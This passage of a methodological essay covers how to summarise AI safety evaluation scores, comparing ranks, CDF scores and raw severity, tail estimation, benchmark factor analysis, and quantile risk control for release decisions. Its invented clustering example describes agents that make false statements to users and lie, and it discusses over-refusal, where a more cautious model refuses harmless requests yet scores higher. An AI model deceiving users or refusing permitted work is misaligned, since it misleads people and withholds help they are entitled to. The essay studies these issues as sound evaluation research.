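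However, the model estimates those steps from how often judges give each mark, which is different from how severe the failures are. If judges rarely give the worst mark, the model will place it far from the others on its scale, whether it stands for a lost file or a death.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines a different fault in language-model judges, whose marks can depend on how the marking scale is numbered. The researchers reversed the numbers on the scale but kept the description of each level, then converted the marks back. A judge that followed only the descriptions would disagree with its original marks no more than it does when it marks the same answers again. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the disagreement was at least as large as this ordinary variation, and no judge was fully immune. This counts against averaging the marks, but it supports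 using ranks only if the numbering leaves the order of the answers unchanged, because otherwise the ranks will be wrong too.

### One set of runs, four different tails

The argument from expected harm is strongest when harm is heavy-tailed, and whether scores look heavy-tailed depends on their scale. Statisticians often measure this with the generalised Pareto distribution, which under broad conditions approximates how far scores go beyond a high threshold. Among scores above the threshold, the probability of exceeding it by more than y is

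P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the size of the excesses and ξ is the tail index. For a heavy tail, ξ is positive and equals 1/α, where α is the exponent in the Pareto formula from the introduction, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If ξ is zero, the formula here becomes e^(−y/σ), so the tail thins exponentially. If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum.

Suppose harm follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a minimum of 1. An evaluator could record the same runs on any of these scales:

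| Scale | Score exceeded by 1 run in 10 | By 1 in 100 | By 1 in 1,000 | Tail index ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm squared | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Harm | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Logarithm of harm (base 10) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| CDF score | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | −1 |

All four scales put the runs in the same order. If only that order means anything, no scale is more correct than another, and calling the harm heavy-tailed makes no sense. But if the harm is measured in dollars, the evaluator can't choose freely among the scales, because a company's total loss is the sum of the dollars, not of their logarithms.

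The last row would show −1 for any continuous distribution of harm. When an evaluator ranks runs against their own distribution, the CDF scores are uniform, so a score above a threshold u is equally likely to be anywhere between u and 1. This gives

P(excess > y) = 1 − y/(1 − u)

which is the generalised Pareto formula with ξ = −1 and σ = 1 − u. Harmless and catastrophic models therefore get the same tail index.

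Normalising against a large outside reference set preserves a little more information. If both the model and the reference set have heavy tails, the tail index of the model's CDF scores is the negative of the ratio of the model's raw tail index to the reference set's. An index of −2 means that the model's raw index is twice the reference set's, but the two could be 0.2 and 0.1 or 2 and 1.

### A toxicity test with 30,000 prompts

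*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines whether the tail index adds information about a model beyond its average and tail mean. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, and a classifier gave each completion a probability s of being toxic. Zhou then repeated the analysis on the log-odds (logit) scale, replacing s with ln(s/(1 − s)).

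| Model | Tail index, probability scale (worst 5%) | Tail index, logit scale (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | −0.099 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.21 | −0.179 |

The logit transform preserves order, so every CDF score is the same on both scales. Yet Mistral Nemo has the heaviest estimated tail on the first scale and the lightest on the second, where its confidence interval overlaps Qwen's. Part of the change is due to different thresholds. For the worst 1% on the probability scale, Mistral Nemo's index is −1.01, because many of its most toxic completions score just below the maximum of 1.

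Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and that the heavy ones came from the classifier's upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so a positive index can't describe its most extreme values. The generalised Pareto distribution also fitted the probabilities poorly for three of the four models. But a light tail on the logit scale doesn't prove that the harm itself has a light tail. The log-odds of a small probability are almost equal to its logarithm, and taking logarithms turns an index of 1 into 0. The classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, and neither scale measures how much harm the text would do. The result therefore supports the case for ranks on this kind of test, because the supposed magnitudes depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

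Small samples can also make tail indices appear to differ by chance. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the input, and the tail index on the probability scale appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The standard error of a difference between two tail indices is about (1 + ξ)√(2/n), where ξ is the tail index and n is the number of scores above the threshold for each model. The pilot had an n of only 100, so with ξ around 0.8 the standard error was about 0.25, and chance could easily have produced the pilot result.

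To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 15.7 × (1 + ξ)² ÷ Δ²

scores above the threshold. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero, this is 1,570 scores, or 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold marks the worst 5%. If ξ were near 1, the number of prompts would quadruple to about 125,600. Zhou's own rule for declaring a difference is stricter, and it had an 80% chance of success only for differences of about 0.15. These figures support people who blame small tests, since even raw scores can't reveal the shape of a tail without thousands of extreme results.

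Only one pair of models, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, had averages and tail means similar enough for a fair test of whether the tail index adds anything to those two measures. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, with overlapping confidence intervals, so Zhou found no evidence that it does. Zhou recommends the tail-mean approach of Nitsure and colleagues for this kind of data, which supports the case for changing the summary. The study covered only one such pair and one toxicity dataset, so it can't show that tail shape never matters.

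### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Even a perfect severity scale wouldn't make it safe to combine all safety results into one number. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. The probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards is

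P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Higher abilities are better here.

The team estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain why the results rise and fall together. For the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness barely correlated with truthfulness (0.01) but did correlate with contextual harm (0.65). One factor was clearly too few, but they couldn't settle whether two or three described the data better.

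A single score also hides trade-offs. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard directly penalises refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on two of those five tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. If a developer makes a model more cautious, so that it gains 0.1 on each of the five and loses 0.4 on OR-Bench-Hard, its unweighted average over all eight rises by (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 8 = 0.0125, although it now refuses many more harmless requests.

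Averaging the model's ranks would also give refusal five times as much weight, so this study doesn't favour either side of the dispute about ranks. It does support reporting the factors separately. It also doesn't measure severity, because it scores every response as 0 or 1. A difficult question is one that most models fail, which may have little to do with how harmful the failure would be.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem within HELM Safety's HarmBench. Assuming a single refusal ability predicted 81 models' results less well than assuming separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text, so averaging these questions with the others mixes memory with willingness to refuse. Three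 other HELM Safety datasets could add little information, because models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the questions in each.

Different benchmarks sometimes rank the same models differently. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared rankings by type of harm, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. For privacy, neither the ranks nor the raw averages from one benchmark reliably show which model is safer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score for five models at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to justify using the score in release decisions.

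### Checking severity against real harm

Researchers would have to compare a score with independent estimates of real harm to tell whether it measures severity. Trauma researchers did this with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 to 6 and which Yu and colleagues cite as a principled severity scale. In 1974 Susan Baker and colleagues compared the grades with deaths among people injured in road crashes. They found that the death rate rose much faster than the grade, so the grades were unevenly spaced, which they could not have learned from the grades alone. They proposed squaring the highest grade in each of a patient's three worst-injured body regions and adding the squares, and this total tracked deaths better.

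A similar check can show that a scale has the wrong order. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted automated-vehicle accidents by a severity field from incident records. The field didn't classify known fatal crashes as "severe", including a 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot and a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car. It probably recorded social or regulatory impact instead of physical harm. Ranking the incidents by this field would have kept the same error.

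Researchers could select a few hundred AI evaluation transcripts from across the raw scale and ask specialists, such as security engineers or doctors, to estimate the damage without seeing the scores. If the estimates rose in proportion to the scores, raw averages would be sound and ranking would discard information about severity. If a score of 10 typically meant 1,000 times as much damage as a score of 5, both ranks and raw scores would understate severe failures, so evaluators should convert scores to estimated damage before averaging. If damage varied as much among runs with the same score as between runs with different scores, ranking would lose little. If the specialists ordered the transcripts differently from the scores, evaluators should trust neither ranks nor averages.

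Researchers have begun to make such estimates. For a mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert severity levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Four failures at level 1 add up to more than one at level 3 with the original numbers (4 against 3), but to less with the experts' weights (0.4 against 1).

The same team estimated what GPT-4 Turbo's copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

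0.6% failure rate × 1% of queries × 0.2% chance of a lawsuit × 3.6 million queries × $31,591 ≈ $13,600

Yu and colleagues round this to $10,000 and call it illustrative. At their high estimate of $2.9 million per case, the same failure rate would produce a total of about $1.25 million.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) links results on two cybersecurity benchmarks to economic damage. It models nine kinds of attack, each with estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. For one kind, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these figures, discussed their answers and then estimated again. Each expert gave a best guess and a confidence interval, using a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence (described in the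 companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as damage, than about probabilities. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since probabilities can't go above 1 and damage has no upper limit. But it supports the defenders' suspicion that magnitudes are the least reliable part of a harm estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

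Rough numbers are still enough for some comparisons. In the earlier example of one catastrophic run in a thousand, an expert could overestimate the damage from that run by a factor of 90 and still correctly identify the more harmful model.

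## Which scores suit clustering, comparison and release decisions

Part of the dispute about ranks arises because people want scores for different purposes. CDF scores are good for grouping similar runs, because they stop one measurement from dominating the others. They are a poor basis for release decisions, which depend on how much damage the worst runs do. For comparing models, several scales make different tests comparable while preserving the size of a failure.

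### Grouping similar runs

An evaluator with thousands of transcripts may use software to sort them into clusters of similar runs, then read a few from each. Many clustering methods rely on Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each measurement. Take five runs from an invented test of 1,000, with two measurements each:

| Run | Money lost | False statements to the user | CDF score, money | CDF score, false statements |
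|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | $150 | 9 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| C | $400 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| D | $5,000 | 9 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| E | $1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.99 |

On the raw numbers, the honest run A is a distance of 51 from the dishonest run B and 300 from C, the other honest run. False statements barely affect these distances because their counts range from 0 to 9, while the losses range up to a million. Software that divides these runs into two clusters will put E alone in one and the remaining four in the other.

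On the CDF scores, A is 0.15 from C and 0.59 from B, so the runs form two much more useful clusters, the honest runs (A and C) and the dishonest ones (B, D and E). But D and E are now only 0.002 apart, although E lost 200 times as much money as D, and they would be just as close if E had lost $6,000.

The scikit-learn guide *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers* shows the same trade-off with California housing data. Most blocks average at most six people per home, but a few average more than 1,200. Dividing by the standard deviation squeezes most occupancy figures between −0.2 and 0.2, while most incomes range from −2 to 4. Among ordinary blocks, the income range is 15 times as wide, so income can contribute up to about 225 times as much as occupancy to a squared distance.

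The library's quantile transformer, which performs CDF normalisation, gives both measurements the same spread but makes outliers "indistinguishable from inliers". It also assigns 0 or 1 to any new value outside the range of the original data. The robust scaler instead uses the median and the middle half of the data, so ordinary values spread out and outliers stay far from them. It suits an evaluator looking for outliers, as the cancer researchers were, but would probably put a run like E in a cluster of its own.

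An evaluator who wants to know what kinds of failure occurred should cluster on the CDF scores, keep the raw severity beside them, and report each cluster's worst run. Here the worst loss is $400 in the honest cluster and $1 million in the dishonest one. Grouping E with B can even help. If both agents lied for the same reason, the $150 run is a near miss, and studying it may show a developer how to prevent the $1 million loss.

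### Comparing tests in different units

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics about countries into one index, calls ranking the simplest way to normalise data. Outliers don't affect it, but "information on levels is lost". The handbook also criticises scores based on percentile bands for sorting countries into different categories even when their results barely differ.

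One of its alternatives is to measure each result against a fixed reference, such as a target. A safety evaluator could divide each kind of harm by the most the developer will accept. In the earlier example where the currency unit decided which model looked safer, model A lost $500 and deleted 2 files, while model B lost $400 and deleted 40. With limits of $10,000 and 100 files, A scores 0.05 and 0.02, and B scores 0.04 and 0.40. A's average is 0.035 and B's is 0.22, whatever the currency unit. A disaster costing $1 million would score 100, so the score would still reflect the size of the loss. Someone has to choose the limits, and different limits could reverse the order, but readers can see that choice and dispute it.

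Logarithms are another option when harms differ by orders of magnitude. An ordinary logarithm fails for a harmless run, because log 0 is minus infinity. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, avoids this problem when training models to generate heavy-tailed data by using

φ(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

For harm scores, which are never negative, this transform is just ln(1 + x). It keeps the order, leaves 0 at 0, and has an exact inverse, e^y − 1, so the score is quantile-preserving. It also turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, which makes the results much easier to plot. Because of the added 1, the result for small harms depends on the unit. For example, $1 becomes 0.69 but 100 cents becomes 4.6.

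Evaluators should be careful about averaging logarithms, however, because the average can almost completely hide a severe failure that is easy to see on a log-scale chart. In the earlier example of one catastrophic run in a thousand, the average logarithm is 0.095 for model A and 0.009 for model B, so B looks safer, as it did with CDF scores, even though B had the catastrophe.

For failure rates, the equivalent is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Reducing a rate from 10% to 1% lowers the logit by 2.40, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.31. On the ordinary scale, the first improvement is ten times as large as the second. A rate of zero again gives minus infinity. Government statisticians who measure deprivation in England deal with this by adding a half to each count, according to the *ID 2025 Technical Report* (2025):

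logit = ln((r + 0.5) ÷ (n − r + 0.5))

where r is the number of cases among n people. With this formula, no failures in 100 runs counts as a rate of about 0.5%, and none in 1,000 runs as about 0.05%, so a model gets more credit for passing a longer test. The statisticians then move the figures for small neighbourhoods towards the average for similar places nearby, because small counts are unreliable. An evaluator could do the same for tasks with few runs, but it would also make a truly dangerous task look more like its harmless neighbours.

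### Stretching the harmful end of the ranks

The same statisticians have a way to stop good ranks from cancelling bad ones. The English Indices of Deprivation rank 33,755 neighbourhoods on seven subjects, including income, health and crime. If the statisticians simply averaged the ranks, a neighbourhood that was the most deprived in one subject and the least deprived in another would come out in the middle. They instead convert each rank to a score from 0 to 100:

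X = −23 × ln(1 − R × (1 − e^(−100/23)))

where R is the rank divided by the number of neighbourhoods, so R = 1 is the most deprived.

| Position (R) | Stretched score (X) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15.6 |
| 0.90 | 50.4 |
| 0.99 | 87.0 |
| 1 | 100 |

The most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods takes up half the scale. A neighbourhood that scores 100 on one subject and almost 0 on another averages 50, which corresponds to the 90th percentile in the technical report. The constant 23 determines how much a low score on one subject cancels a high score on another, and a larger constant would allow more cancellation.

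An AI evaluator could use this formula to combine several categories of harm. Suppose that, in a large pool of models, one model is the worst for fraud and the best in three other categories, while a second is at the 70th percentile for harm in all four. Their average ranks are about 0.25 and 0.70, so the first looks much safer. Their average stretched scores are almost equal, at 25 and 27. Stretching therefore gives the bad fraud result much more weight, but three good results can still outweigh it.

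For whole districts, the statisticians publish both an average rank and an average score based on the stretched ranks. A district with both very rich and very poor neighbourhoods tends to look more deprived on the average score than on the average rank. The technical report recommends considering several summaries and says that none is best.

Stretched ranks, like the steeply rising ranks from medicine, don't restore the information about severity that ranking removes. The formula suits an evaluator who has only ranks, or trusts only the order of the raw scores, and wants a terrible result in one category to remain visible.

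### A CDF with a fitted tail

To tell apart new runs above the highest reference score, which would all get a CDF score of 1, an evaluator can use the empirical CDF for ordinary scores and fit a curve to the tail. Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn did this in 1991 to study several extreme measurements together. With the generalised Pareto distribution above a threshold u, the combined CDF is

F(x) = empirical CDF, for x up to u

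F(x) = 1 − ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), for x above u

where ζ is the share of reference runs above the threshold, and σ and ξ describe the size and heaviness of the tail.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 reference runs do more than $10 of damage, and the fitted values are ξ = 1 and σ = 10. The share of runs that do more than $x of damage is then 0.5/x. A run that does $1,000 of damage has a CDF score of 0.9995, and one that does $1 million scores 0.9999995. Each score converts back to exactly one amount, even for damage beyond that of the worst reference run.

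The two scores still differ by only 0.0005, so averaging them would hide the severe failure as before. It is better to report how often the model is expected to exceed each amount, as engineers do for floods. That is once in 2,000 runs for the first amount and once in two million for the second.

The fitted tail can be badly wrong, though. In *A Mixture Model for Unsupervised Tail Estimation*, Holden and Haug (2009) note that the estimates depend heavily on the threshold where the tail begins. A low threshold introduces bias because the tail formula may not fit, while a high one leaves few scores for fitting the formula. They propose estimating the threshold and both parts of the distribution together, but warn that the tail curve can then describe most of the ordinary data.

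In the example, only 50 scores lie above the threshold, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.28. If ξ were 0.8 instead of 1, the million-dollar run would be expected once in 27 million runs. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw score beside the fitted one, and treat the frequency as an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Setting limits before a release

Deciding whether to release a model requires a limit in raw units and an allowance for bad luck in the test. The following invented data set of 1,000 runs, measured by the damage each would have done, has two severe failures:

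| Damage per run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| $1 | 900 |
| $10 | 90 |
| $100 | 8 |
| $20,000 | 1 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 |

The sample's 99% quantile is $10, since 990 of the 1,000 runs did no more damage than that. The true quantile could be higher. On average, ten of every 1,000 runs should reach it, and the chance that at least five do is about 97%. If at least five do, the fifth-highest score, which is $100 here, must be at or above the true quantile. So $100 is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence. The calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but neither severe failure affects the result.

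The 99.9% quantile is $20,000, but 1,000 runs are too few to set a 95% upper confidence limit on it, because the highest score has only a 63% chance of reaching the true quantile. An evaluator would need 2,995 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

The tail mean for the worst 1% of runs is (8 × $100 + $20,000 + $1,000,000) ÷ 10, or $102,080. It shows the severity directly, but almost all of it comes from the $1,000,000 run.

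A developer can also set a severity limit that no run may reach, whatever the model's average score. If the limit is $10,000 of damage, this model fails despite its other 998 runs. Applying this rule only requires judging reliably whether a run reached the limit, so unlike the tail mean, it also works for categories such as "lethal".

The threshold is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. If neither failure had appeared, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures would still have been 0.3%. A developer therefore has to specify the number of runs as well as the threshold.

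Limits on the rate of ordinary errors don't replace a severity threshold. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, describe a method that withholds doubtful answers. On average, it gives 77% of answers while keeping the error rate at 2%. They acknowledge that this kind of guarantee covers the frequency of errors but not their severity.

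*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a procedure for approving business agents in which evaluators must fix the loss measure, the tail level, the acceptable risk and the confidence level before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could choose whichever tail level made the model pass. If the test has too few tail cases for a precise limit, the outcome is "insufficient evidence", and the developer may not relax the threshold.

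The procedure calculates the upper limit with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test results and recalculates the tail mean. This is a weakness because no new sample can contain a failure worse than the worst one in the test. For the invented data, the 95% upper limit is about $302,000. If the two worst runs had instead done only $200 and $300 of damage, no resampled tail mean could have exceeded $300.

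### Quantile risk control

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, developed a method that does allow for failures worse than those in the test. It gives an upper limit R⁺ on a chosen risk R, such as a quantile or tail mean, with the guarantee

P(R ≤ R⁺) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of tests would produce a limit at or above the true risk. The method has four steps:

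1. Sort the n raw scores from least to most harmful.
2. For each position i, calculate a number bᵢ so that, with probability 1 − δ, the true CDF is at least bᵢ at the i-th score, for all positions at once.
3. Join these numbers into a staircase that lies below the true CDF, and put the remaining probability, 1 − bₙ, at the highest harm possible.
4. Calculate the quantile or tail mean of this staircase.

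Underestimating the CDF overestimates harm, so the result is cautious. Because of the probability integral transform, the bᵢ in the second step depend on n and δ but not on how harmful the runs were. The method uses ranks to work out the probabilities, then uses the raw scores to measure the harm.

The simplest version uses only the highest score. With 1,000 runs, the true CDF at that score is at least 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.997, with 95% confidence. Up to 0.3% of runs could therefore be worse than anything in the test. If no run can do more than $10 million of damage, the limit on the tail mean for the worst 1% is

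0.7 × $1 million + 0.3 × $10 million = $3.7 million

because 0.7 percentage points of that 1% are at the highest observed score and 0.3 are at the ceiling.

This limit is 36 times the observed tail mean, and most of it comes from failures that nobody has seen. If the two severe failures had caused only $200 and $300 of damage, the limit would still be about $3.0 million. Bringing it below $10,000 would take about 300,000 runs, even if none of them failed severely. Without a ceiling on the damage, the method gives no finite limit on the tail mean, though it can still limit lower quantiles.

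Better versions use many of the scores at once, but their bounds are still conservative. On an image-labelling task with losses between 0 and 1, the best of them gave a guaranteed upper bound of 0.419 on the tail mean, which was actually 0.207. A cruder method gave a bound of 1, the maximum possible loss.

A single staircase gives valid limits for every weighted average of quantiles, so a regulator could ask for a different tail level after the test without invalidating the guarantee. Testing several models weakens the guarantee, so to cover m models at once, the evaluator replaces δ with δ/m. For 20 versions of a model, that would raise the $3.7 million limit to about $6.4 million.

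The guarantee also requires the test runs to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the runs after release. Repeated runs on one task may not be independent, and attackers who invent new tricks change the distribution after release.

### Versions for language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. In its example, an organisation has 25 candidate prompts and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The software returns the prompts that meet this requirement, and the organisation picks the most helpful of them.

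A rule like this would not catch rare severe failures, because it places no limit on the other 7.5% of answers. A chatbot that gives a million answers could produce 75,000 extremely toxic ones and still comply. The organisation could instead limit the tail mean, which the framework also allows. Zollo and colleagues extend some of the limits to cases where users' queries differ from the test queries, but the extended limits still require a loss with a known maximum.

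*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* describes a way to filter a model's answers to keep the tail mean within a limit. The model writes several answers to each test prompt, and an automatic scorer removes those above a cut-off. Human raters then score the answers, and each prompt's loss is the worst human rating among the answers that passed. The method chooses the highest cut-off at which the estimated tail mean, plus a margin for sampling error, stays within the limit. After release, the model gives an answer that passes the filter or declines to respond.

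The guarantee doesn't require the automatic scorer to agree with people, although a poor scorer will make the chatbot refuse more often. But the margin comes from a normal approximation that is exact only as the number of prompts grows without limit. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested it with 200 calibration examples on images and short texts. The tail mean stayed within the limit in only about 84% of 1,000 trials, too few to meet the guarantee. The older methods kept the tail mean within the limit in every trial, but only because they were far too cautious.

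Shi and colleagues propose a method that is valid for small samples and less cautious. The n calibration losses divide the possible range into n + 1 bins, and the m future losses must each fall into one of them. If the old and new losses come from the same distribution, without ties, every way of distributing the m losses among the bins is equally likely, with probability

m! × n! ÷ (m + n)!

The method rounds each future loss up to the top of its bin, calculates the risk under every distribution, and takes the 1 − δ quantile of those risks. In the published trials, which covered the tail mean and a range of quantiles, the risk stayed within the limit 90% to 96% of the time.

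The top bin runs from the highest observed loss to the maximum possible loss. With 1,000 test runs and 1,000 future runs, there is a 50% chance that at least one future run falls into this bin. The method then has to assume that run has the maximum loss, which remains a problem if the harm scale has no upper limit. Shi and colleagues tested the method on tumour images, object labels and emotion labels with losses between 0 and 1, so their results give little evidence of how it would perform on rare catastrophes.

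### What each summary reports

The table applies these options to the 1,000 invented runs. The last column shows the results if the two severe failures had done $200 and $300 of damage, which would have left every run in the same order.

| Summary | Severe failures of $20,000 and $1 million | Same runs at $200 and $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CDF score (runs ranked against each other, ties counted as half) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
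| Stretched rank of the worst run | 100 | 100 |
| Average of ln(1 + damage), converted back to dollars | $1.46 | $1.43 |
| 99% quantile | $10 | $10 |
| 95% upper limit on the 99% quantile | $100 | $100 |
| 99.9% quantile | $20,000 | $200 |
| Average damage | $1,023 | $3.10 |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | $102,080 | $130 |
| 95% upper limit on that tail mean (ceiling of $10 million) | $3.7 million | $3.0 million |
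| Runs at $10,000 or more | 2 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on the rate of such runs | 0.63% | 0.30% |

The mean CDF score, the stretched rank and the 99% quantile are identical in the two columns, and the average logarithm is nearly identical. The 99% quantile misses both failures even though it is in dollars, so a raw scale is not enough by itself. The average damage, the tail mean and the count of severe runs all show the difference.

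The upper limits on the tail mean differ by less than a quarter, because most of each limit comes from possible failures that didn't occur in the test. A developer should use the count and the tail mean to decide whether to block a release, and the upper limits to decide whether the test was large enough to justify releasing. Here the count is enough to block the release, once someone has read the two transcripts and confirmed the damage. In the milder case nothing blocks the release, but a developer who needs evidence that the tail mean is below $10,000 would have to run a much larger test.

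### When a score must be quantile-preserving

An evaluator can find out whether ranks are enough by imagining that the worst run did 100 times as much damage and kept its place in the order. If that should change the decision, the score has to be quantile-preserving. This is the case when the evaluator wants to:

- apply a fixed limit, such as $10,000 of damage or any lethal outcome
- estimate total or average harm
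- compare results from different years or different sets of models
- score new runs that may be worse than the whole reference set, or forecast failures that the test didn't contain

For release decisions, the evaluator needs raw scores or a fitted tail distribution, because ranking a new extreme score against a stored list of old scores doesn't show how far beyond them it is.

Ranks are enough for choosing which transcript to read first, clustering, or testing whether one model is slightly worse than another on most runs. They also lose little information when the raw score is only pass or fail. In that case, the evaluator should start by changing what the judge records.
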